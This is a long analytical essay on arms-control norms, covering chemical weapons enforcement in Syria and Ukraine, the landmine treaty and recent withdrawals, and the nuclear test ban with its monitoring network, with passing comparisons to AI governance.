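"Declared" is an important qualification. On 21 August 2013, Syrian government forces attacked the Damascus suburb of Ghouta with sarin, killing hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* argues that the attack stopped a rebel advance when President Bashar al-Assad was close to defeat. If so, gas can still be very useful to a weak army fighting an enemy without protection. This is consistent with Devereaux's argument, which is about strong armies.

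Syria joined the Convention a few weeks later under pressure from Russia and the United States. It did so to avert air strikes by the United States and its allies, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The norm alone would probably not have persuaded Syria to join. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by 2014, but it kept other weapons and went on using them. United Nations and OPCW investigators repeatedly found that government forces had used sarin and barrel bombs filled with chlorine, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

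At first, OPCW inspectors could establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria but could not name the culprit. A joint investigation with the United Nations named culprits until Russia blocked its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members voted to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

The OPCW's investigators work slowly. In January 2026 they reported on an attack at Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier, finding reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces had dropped at least one cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people. It was the seventh incident they had investigated, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

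The penalties were also late and uneven. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, after another sarin attack, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, nearly eight years after Ghouta. According to Newsday, no member had received this punishment before. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

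Since then inspectors have learned how much his government concealed. Syria originally acknowledged chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW believes there may have been another 100 (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). By March 2026 the OPCW had settled only 7 of the 26 questions it had raised about Syria's declarations. The remaining 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

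Even with a cooperative government, the work is difficult. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. Syrian officials told them the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that might have come from the cylinders, and the authorities promised to investigate.

The search went better in May, when inspectors and Syrian officials discovered 42 undeclared aerial bombs. Syria declared them, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. The Executive Council had restored Syria's voting rights by consensus in July. In early November, an OPCW team found what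 it believed was more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

The Syrian case shows a basic weakness of inspection. Inspectors helped destroy a large arsenal and documented the government's lies, but they could not find everything while that government controlled the country. They have learned most of what they have found since then because a revolution overthrew it.

### Ukraine

In Ukraine the disputed chemical is mainly CS, a common tear gas. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) describes Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and shoot them in the open. This is again a trench war, where Devereaux's argument suggests gas would be useful. Ukraine alleges more than 14,000 cases involving tear gas and other toxic chemicals since 2022. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds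 Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) adds that soldiers needed medical attention in about 3,000 of them.

The evidence is strongest for a single attack. On 20 September 2024, a small drone dropped a grenade on a Ukrainian border-guard post near the village of Illinka. OPCW-approved laboratories found CS tear gas in samples from the scene. Ukrainian investigators used the grenade, digital evidence and a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel to conclude that Russian forces were responsible. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) reports that the OPCW judged that Ukraine had collected and handled the evidence properly, but did not itself say who dropped the grenade.

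Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Its envoy said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent more dangerous than tear gas. The OPCW's three published reports on its visits to Ukraine confirm only the tear gas CS.

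So far the penalties have been mostly diplomatic. Russia failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028* reports. The European Union recently extended its sanctions on people involved in spreading or using chemical weapons and said on 18 November 2026 that it was ready to add more, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The next day, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect, alleging that he ordered attacks in which Russian troops dropped at least seven gas grenades. They have little prospect of bringing him to court while the war lasts.

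On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents as weapons and asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. The Ukrainian report had gone to all 193 OPCW members (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*), so fewer than one in five signed the statement. The others did not necessarily approve of Russia's actions, but their silence reduces the pressure the condemnation puts on Russia.

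### Has a broken norm failed if governments still condemn the breach?

No government accused of these attacks has defended gas as a legitimate weapon. Iraq refused to admit using it even as the evidence mounted, and Price thinks its denials strengthened the idea that gas is abnormal. Assad's government and Russia have also denied the accusations. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, they contest the facts but not the norm's validity.

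E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* reports that many commentators thought the response to Syria had reinforced the norm, despite the lack of military strikes after Ghouta and the poor prospects for prosecution. This argument needs some caution, because if every condemned attack counts as support for the norm, no attack could count against it.

Better evidence would be a change in how many governments use or keep chemical weapons. By that measure the norm has done well. Russia and the United States no longer have the arsenals they declared, and only a handful of governments have used gas on a large scale since 1945. The Carnegie Council, however, expects chemical attacks to continue and the system of control to weaken. The use of tear gas in Ukraine may be an early case of this, because soldiers can easily tell themselves that a gas police use on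 crowds is not really a chemical weapon.

The norm has failed most clearly to protect people who cannot retaliate. It did little to help Ethiopian soldiers, Kurdish villagers and Syrian civilians during the attacks on them, and most of the people who ordered those attacks never faced a court for them.

OPCW members could make it harder to get away with a chemical attack by letting the organisation name perpetrators in any country. At present it can do so on its own authority only in Syria, under a decision members passed in 2018 by 82 votes to 24. Its head told members in March 2026 that a similar arrangement for another country would need a new decision, and that the OPCW could not act on its own initiative over reports of chemical attacks in Sudan. By late November 2026, members had not made such a decision for Ukraine.

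## What did the landmine ban achieve without the largest military powers?

The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, though all three have joined the treaty against chemical weapons. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty give up antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Campaigners and middle-sized states secured the treaty without the three powers, and it had 166 members by 2025. Five members, all neighbours of Russia, have since left.

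### A treaty written in fourteen months

Armies long regarded mines as ordinary weapons. They laid them to protect important positions or steer attackers into the line of fire, so most of the victims were soldiers. According to Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, this changed from the Vietnam War onwards, as poorly trained forces with little money came to rely on mines in long civil wars and often laid them where civilians lived. Many of these mines stayed in the ground after the fighting ended. In the late 1990s the US State Department estimated that 59 to 69 million remained, and Rutherford reports that mines killed more than 24,000 people a year, most of them civilians.

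Before the ban, international law did little to restrict landmines. As late as 1994, every state considered them legal. Governments had agreed to minimal restrictions in 1980, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and they strengthened the protocol in May 1996. But the CCW works by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. Campaigners against autonomous weapons later met the same obstacle there.

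The demand for a complete ban came from outside government. Several charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992, and by 1999 it included more than 1,400 organisations in about 90 countries. In March 1995, Belgium became the first state to ban landmines by law.

In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by inviting governments to return fourteen months later to sign a finished treaty. Opponents could block a ban in the CCW by withholding their consent, but they had no veto over this treaty. The governments that wanted a ban could write it among themselves and let the others decide whether to join. The drawback was that the heaviest users of mines could stay out.

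About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, close to the one-third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip. Negotiators adopted the text on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. A state signs a treaty to announce that it intends to join, but it is bound only once it ratifies, which usually requires a vote in parliament. Finnemore and Sikkink confuse the two steps when they write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty that December.

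Canada signed and ratified the treaty on the same day. Most countries took longer. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the ICBL-CMC campaign, counts only 44 ratifications by 1 March 1999, when the treaty took effect. The Marshall Islands signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2025. The signatures of December 1997 were thus mostly promises, and the binding commitments came over the following years. The process was still very fast for arms control. Rutherford credits the campaigners with cutting the negotiations from the usual decades to about fourteen months.

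The treaty's terms are strict. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their own minefields within ten, and they may not exempt themselves from any part of the treaty. Enforcement is much weaker. The treaty has no standing inspectorate like the OPCW's, so members report on themselves, and the campaigners who publish *Landmine Monitor* do much of the independent checking.

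### Why governments hurried to join

In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price argues that landmine campaigners shifted the burden of proof. Armies had never had to justify their mines. Once photographs and stories of maimed civilians had reached the public, campaigners could ask each government why its army needed mines, and a government without a convincing answer found it hard to keep refusing a ban. Campaigners could also appeal to an older principle, since the Red Cross had objected in the 1970s that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

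Rutherford finds that the governments opposed to a ban gave incoherent arguments, perhaps because few officials had thought about the question. By the early 1980s the American armed forces had only one manual that dealt with mines and humanitarian law. The timing was also lucky. Mark Gwozdecky, a Canadian diplomat who worked on the treaty, told a forum in Ottawa in December 1997 that arms control negotiators had had little else on their agenda.

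Shifting the burden of proof works best against a weapon of doubtful value. If generals had thought mines indispensable, they would have been ready to justify keeping them. Rutherford limits his conclusions to weapons that harm civilians and have "a dubious military utility".

Neither account quite explains why governments competed to be first. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped the norm to take off. Scholars usually assume that a new norm needs the support of great powers or succeeds in spite of them. Petrova thinks that governments supported the ban early because they wanted to be leaders, and that campaigners encouraged this by praising the first to act. In the standard model, by contrast, states copy their peers and campaigners shame those that are slow to act. Opposition from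 the strongest states could have helped by leaving Canada room to lead the campaign.

Petrova uses governments' own statements and policies to date their support for the ban. She finds that support began in August 1994, almost three years before the supposed tipping point, so the cascade did not need a third of the world's states to set it off. In *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, she also questions the common view that campaigners and other weak actors won over middle powers mainly by persuasion.

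Petrova's argument is weakened by her choice of cases, because landmines and cluster munitions both ended in a treaty. They show that a norm can spread against the wishes of great powers, but not how often such opposition stops one from spreading. The United States was also a half-hearted opponent. President Clinton was an early champion of a ban, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), and his government stayed out of the treaty because it wanted to keep mines on the Korean peninsula.

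### Stockpiles, production and use

The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles. By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Destroying mines is harder to reverse than a promise not to use them, because a government must then make or buy new ones before it can lay any. Two members, Greece and Ukraine, are in breach because they still have stocks they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively. Another 62 members keep some mines for training and research, which the treaty allows. Worldwide, states still hold millions of mines, according to a United Nations report summarised in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

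Clearing land has gone more slowly. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. But of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines in 2025, 26 had been working on clearance for twenty years or more. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), an announcement by the mine-clearance charity MAG.

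Production of antipersonnel mines has shrunk to a handful of countries, at least for now. Landmine Monitor lists 12 states outside the treaty that make them or have not ruled out making them. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively making or developing them in 2025. China is on the list, but the researchers knew of no current production there. The trade has not quite stopped, since Iran recently advertised some mines for export.

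The treaty's influence on countries that did not join is harder to judge, but the strongest evidence for it comes from the United States. From the late 1990s until 2024, American forces used banned mines in a single incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States made no new ones, and it spent more than any other country on clearing mines elsewhere. Bower (2015), in *Norms Without the Great Powers*, argues that a treaty creates expectations that affect members and non-members alike. His *Entrapping Gulliver* traces how this happened in American policy over 25 years. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians repeatedly drew officials into arguments about the harm mines do. To reduce the criticism, successive administrations adopted more and more of the campaigners' language without joining the treaty, and the armed forces began to look for alternatives.

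However, pressure from campaigners may explain part of American restraint, but not all of it. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, before the treaty and when the international campaign had barely begun. It also has no hostile army on its borders and can attack from the air, so it probably gave up less than most countries would have.

Other states outside the treaty changed much less. Global Rift overstates Russia's restraint when it says that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided mines. Rutherford lists Russian use in Chechnya, Dagestan and Georgia, and Russian forces have laid mines extensively in Ukraine since the 2022 invasion. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaign began its annual reports in 1999.

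### Casualties

Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and explosives left over from war, the most since 2020 and 10 per cent more than in 2024. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, gives 1,955 deaths and 4,930 injuries, which leaves a few dozen people not listed as either killed or injured. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians.

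The number of deaths is about a twelfth of the 24,000 a year that Rutherford reports for the 1990s. The comparison is unreliable, because the older figure is a rough estimate, while Landmine Monitor counts recorded cases and certainly misses some. Campaigners in the 1990s also had reason to prefer high estimates. Deaths have very probably fallen a long way since then, but nobody can say exactly how far, or how much of the fall is due to the treaty rather than to the end of particular wars.

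The recent rise is easier to explain, because just over half of the casualties in 2025 were in two countries that never joined the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, an increase of more than half in one year. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition contributed to the worldwide total. That is plainly true of Myanmar, but the casualties in Syria are mostly from the war that ended with the fall of Assad, after which many Syrians came home to land full of old mines and unexploded shells.

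The treaty also doesn't reach many of the explosives that kill people. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 of the 6,279 recorded casualties, more than any other type. Rebel groups make many of these mines and cannot join a treaty between states. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, about a quarter of the total. That number is still a bad sign, because it tripled between 2020 and 2024 and was the highest since 2011.

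### Five withdrawals and a suspension

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced a similar plan two weeks later. Members can leave six months after giving notice, unless they are at war. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson calls this the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

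The decision to leave the treaty is odd because some of the armies concerned had recently said they could do without mines. ICBL-CMC quotes the commander of Latvia's armed forces, who argued in January 2024 that mines do little against mechanised infantry, that minefields need watching day and night, and that more modern weapons work better. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country could be defended without leaving the treaty. The Finnish forces said in 2022 that they did not regard mines as a critical capability.

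The withdrawals do not by themselves prove that soldiers found they needed mines after all. The ministers made their recommendation only three months after the Estonian commander's statement, and Russia had been laying mines in Ukraine for years by then. The ministers may have had new military advice, which can't be ruled out because Finland never published its review. They may also have wanted to show voters and Moscow that they would use every available means of defence.

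But Finland, Lithuania and Poland all said they would start producing landmines, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of them.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was at war, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow this. Landmine Monitor had already found growing signs that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines, and its 2026 report confirms that Ukraine has used them. The United States had helped supply the mines, announcing two shipments in November and December 2024 that seemed to end its 1992 moratorium on exporting them.

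The other members responded mildly. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", but asked Ukraine only to engage further with them. They expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Many governments evidently sympathised with countries that feared a Russian attack. Their sympathy is understandable, but it also gives any other frightened member reason to expect few consequences for leaving.

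The United States moved in the same direction. On 2 December 2025 the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, issued a directive that cancelled the more restrictive policy of 2022 and removed the geographical limits on American use of mines. Commanders in the field can decide where and when to lay "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty bans even though they are designed to destroy or disable themselves after a time. If Bower is right that earlier administrations were trying to avoid criticism, this one seems unconcerned about it.

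### Did the ban hold only where armies had no need of mines?

A sceptic can make a strong case that governments gave up a weapon they did not expect to need and took it back when they became afraid. South Korea, India and Pakistan face hostile neighbours and never joined the ban. The five countries that left it all border Russia, and Ukraine began using mines when it was fighting for its survival. On this view, most of the 55 million mines that governments destroyed were surplus.

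Civil wars provide evidence against the sceptic's view. Landmine Monitor 2026 found that armed groups had recently laid mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The governments of these countries are fighting long internal wars, the kind in which, according to Rutherford, poor armies found mines most attractive. Yet the report names none of these governments as users of mines. It names Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine, of which only Ukraine is a member. Investigators also found evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, but could not confirm who had laid them.

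Lebanon's decision to join is also hard for the sceptic to explain, because it has fought repeated wars with Israel, which is outside the treaty, and it joined while the five were leaving. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the membership at 162 after these changes. No sixth country had yet followed the five by late November 2026.

The ban therefore seems to restrain most of its members, including some at war, but it has not reliably restrained governments that fear invasion by a stronger neighbour that uses mines itself. The campaigners chose a clear, absolute rule, which makes this problem worse because a government that wants even a few mines has to leave the treaty or break it. Allowing mines on threatened borders might have kept Finland and Poland in the treaty, and perhaps brought in the United States, which wanted an exception for Korea. But it would also have given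 every other government an excuse to claim an exception of its own.

The campaign could succeed without the great powers because giving up mines mostly benefits the country that does it. When Mozambique or Croatia clears a minefield, its farmers are safer, whatever Russia does. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, Russia was not a critical state for most of the world, though it turned out to be one for its neighbours. A coalition of middle-sized states could not protect its people from dangerous AI just by agreeing not to build it.

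## Why did nuclear test explosions nearly stop under a treaty that never entered into force?

The movement against nuclear testing could achieve little without the great powers, because they did nearly all the testing. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 1,745 of the 2,056 explosions listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Governments set off 706 in the 1960s and four in the 2010s, and nobody has confirmed one since September 2017. Yet the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which bans all nuclear test explosions, has never entered into force.

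### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, dropped radioactive ash on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. By the early 1960s scientists were finding radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in milk and children's teeth, which gave people thousands of miles from any test site a personal reason to object.

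The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958, after a rush that brought the year's total to 116, about twice that of 1957. Their moratorium had no treaty or inspections to enforce it. France took no part and tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the world total reached 178, the highest for any year, which suggests that the moratorium probably delayed more tests than it prevented.

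In August 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground tests because the governments could not agree on how to check for them. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the Soviet Union several times a year to find out whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes. Soviet leaders suspected spying and would accept no more than three visits a year.

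The table below shows what happened next. It combines the Arms Control Association's totals with *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that separates underground tests from the rest. The table leaves out the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| Period | Atmosphere or under water | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
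| 1945–49 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1950s | 269 | 22 | 291 |
| 1960s | 206 | 500 | 706 |
| 1970s | 45 | 505 | 550 |
| 1980s | 1 | 438 | 439 |
| 1990s | 0 | 57 | 57 |
| 2000s | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2010s | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Testing moved underground and became more frequent, rising from about 36 tests a year between 1951 and 1958 to about 54 a year between 1964 and 1989. A fully contained underground test releases negligible fallout, according to the United Nations, although some tests leaked. The treaty therefore dealt with the harm that had driven public protest, since people had objected to fallout more than to the bomb itself, but it left the three governments free to develop new warheads.

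That objection did influence countries outside the treaty. France and China never joined and carried out all 69 atmospheric tests after 1963. But France moved its tests underground after 1974, following protests and a lawsuit by Australia and New Zealand, and China did the same after 1980.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 added a limit on the size of tests but did not make them rarer. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty was still awaiting approval in the American Senate during the Reagan years, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. It took effect only in 1990, after scientists from each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site.

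### Why the great powers stopped in the 1990s

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, carrying out 14 tests in 1986. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and carried out 23 tests that year.

In Kazakhstan, a protest movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov campaigned from 1989 to close the main Soviet test site. Soviet tests fell from 16 in 1988 to seven in 1989 and one in 1990, which was the last. This time the United States followed. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium that President George H. W. Bush did not want, and the last American test took place that September. Britain had tested only in Nevada since 1962, so it had to stop as well.

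In both 1986 and 1992, there were protests against testing, a unilateral Soviet halt was in place, and seismologists could detect large underground tests. The main difference in 1992 was that the Cold War had ended, and with it most of the American demand for new warheads. Campaigners had kept the idea of a ban alive for decades, but they succeeded when the two biggest testers had much less to lose by stopping.

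France and China took longer to stop. France paused testing in 1992 but, despite worldwide protests, carried out six more tests between September 1995 and January 1996. China last tested on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before it signed the CTBT. Both apparently wanted to finish their test programmes before committing to the ban.

Countries without nuclear weapons also had some leverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they promise not to acquire such weapons, was due to expire or be renewed in 1995. They agreed to extend it indefinitely on the understanding that negotiators would finish a test ban by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

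Those negotiations had begun in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. India refused its consent, and the talks ended in August 1996 without agreement. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international federation of doctors against nuclear weapons, describes how supporters then took the unusual step of bringing the text to the United Nations General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, and all five established nuclear powers signed on 24 September.

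### Forty-four vetoes

The supporters had got round India's veto in Geneva, but the treaty gave each of 44 named states a veto over its entry into force, because it takes effect only after all of them have ratified it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces the list, which covers countries that belonged to the Geneva conference, took part in its 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors. The aim was to include every country that might be able to build a bomb. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to bind themselves while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India resented being named in a treaty it had just rejected and said it would not sign.

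Thirty-five of the 44 required states have ratified, according to the United Nations disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. Russia ratified in 2000 but later withdrew its ratification. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The landmine treaty, by contrast, needed ratifications from any 40 states, so Russia and China could stay out without keeping it from entering into force.

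A rule that requires all 44 states to ratify can easily fail even when most governments are willing. If each state had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify is only about one in ten (0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10). In reality the odds are worse, because several holdouts are waiting for a rival to ratify. Pakistan has long tied its position to India's, and Egypt to Israel's. Around 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, thought that China would probably ratify if the United States did.

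The treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the American Senate, so thirty-four of the hundred senators can keep it from taking effect anywhere in the world. When the Senate voted in 1999, the treaty fell well short. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the treaty's opponents, mainly Republicans, argued that a ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected. President Obama promised in 2009 to try again "immediately and aggressively", but he never brought the treaty to a vote.

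The treaty provides no way around this. Countries that have ratified it may hold conferences, but these can only decide, by consensus, how to speed up the missing ratifications, as NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. The CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025) noted "with regret" that the nuclear powers whose ratifications were still missing had made no tangible progress since 2023.

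Still, a treaty can have some legal effect before it enters into force. A state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose, and in 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that any nuclear test would defeat the purpose of the CTBT. Governments have carried out ten tests since the CTBT opened for signature, two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea. None of the three had signed. This does not show that signing restrained the countries that did sign, because a government that still planned to test had good reason not to sign.

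### Detecting an explosion

The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, already monitors for nuclear tests, although its treaty is not in force. In early 2026, 307 of its 337 planned monitoring facilities were working.

Monitoring stations detect underground tests mainly with seismometers. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground as they travel. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other and produce more of the waves that shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. Other stations use underwater microphones to listen for blasts at sea, or detect very low-pitched sound in the air.

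None of these methods can prove that an explosion was nuclear, since a large chemical blast produces similar waves. To find that proof, the CTBTO has stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can seep out of an underground test for days afterwards. The stations may find nothing if the test site is well sealed.

The treaty's monitoring network can detect explosions anywhere that are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the CTBTO (2026). It detected all six North Korean tests. It can detect smaller explosions at old test sites, where analysts have records of earlier explosions for comparison. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate that the network might detect explosions of a few tons at such sites.

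A government could try to hide a test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock. Liang draws on a 2012 study by the American National Academies, which found that a cavity in salt had once made an explosion look 70 times smaller. The Academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, so a 300-ton test in granite might look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The network would probably miss a test of that apparent size in most places but might detect it at a known test site. The Academies also warned that a tester could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work.

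Tests this small have some military value. According to the National Academies, explosions under 100 tons could help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its bomb designs. But no country could test a modern hydrogen bomb near full power without being detected. Monitoring therefore protects the most important part of the ban. Explosions, unlike AI training, shake the ground, which makes them easier to detect.

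The treaty would let members send inspectors at short notice to the site of a small event that looks suspicious, but only after it enters into force. The Senate's worry about undetected cheating has therefore helped block these inspections, which are the best way to investigate suspected cheating.

### Why governments have held back since then

Stigma is part of the reason. *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) stresses the treaty's role in turning the ban on testing into a worldwide norm. The best evidence for this view comes from countries that had no legal duty to refrain from testing. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998 and met with sanctions and condemnation. Both then announced moratoria, and neither has tested since, although they remain rivals and are still building up their arsenals. France had planned as many as eight tests in 1995 and 1996 but stopped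 after six. North Korea, which was already isolated and had fewer ties to lose, kept testing for eleven years.

The effect of detection is harder to isolate. North Korea's leaders announced their tests, so the prospect of discovery did not deter them. Monitoring probably does more to reassure the other powers than to deter tests. A government that can be fairly sure its rivals are not testing large weapons has less reason to test its own.

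New technology has also made it easier to forgo test explosions. American laboratories now study their warheads with supercomputers, powerful lasers and subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (nuclear-news, 2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque that should subject weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade. Such experiments help show that old warheads still work and that new designs would work.

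However, the United States built up most of this programme after it stopped testing, so simulation better explains why the moratorium has lasted than why it began. Because of simulation, the ban now restrains arms development less than its early supporters hoped. The United States is using the Albuquerque plant to compete in an arms race with Russia and China while observing the moratorium.

A more cynical explanation is that the leading powers wanted to preserve their advantage. Simulations work best when scientists can check them against data from real explosions, and the United States has data from 1,030 tests, compared with China's 45. Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, reports a consensus among the specialists he consulted that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. In this respect the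 test ban combines norm-building and control, because it applies the same rule to every country and also protects the lead of those with the most test data.

But self-interest leaves much unexplained. The United States already had a large lead in tests in the 1970s but kept testing for two more decades. The senators who rejected the treaty in 1999 thought it would harm American interests. China had conducted far fewer tests than its main rivals when it joined the moratorium, so it gave up more than they did.

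These causes have reinforced one another. The end of the Cold War removed much of the military demand for testing, and simulation has since met most of the rest. Stigma then made it embarrassing to resume, and countries could safely hold off because monitoring would probably reveal whether others were testing. As with poison gas, the norm has held best where breaking it offered little gain. Testing could offer more to a country that wants new types of warhead and has little test data to work from.

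### Accusations and threats

In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification to "mirror" the United States, according to the Arms Control Association. It remains a signatory, so it is still obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

The American challenge came two years later, on 30 October 2025, when President Trump wrote that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was not clear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), a podcast by two arms control specialists, points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons, and that some people took the order to be about missiles. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied any plans to resume explosive tests.

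On 6 February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding its activities by decoupling. He said it was also preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing. American officials had voiced suspicions about China's Lop Nur test site since 2019. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, adds that a 2020 State Department report described China blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

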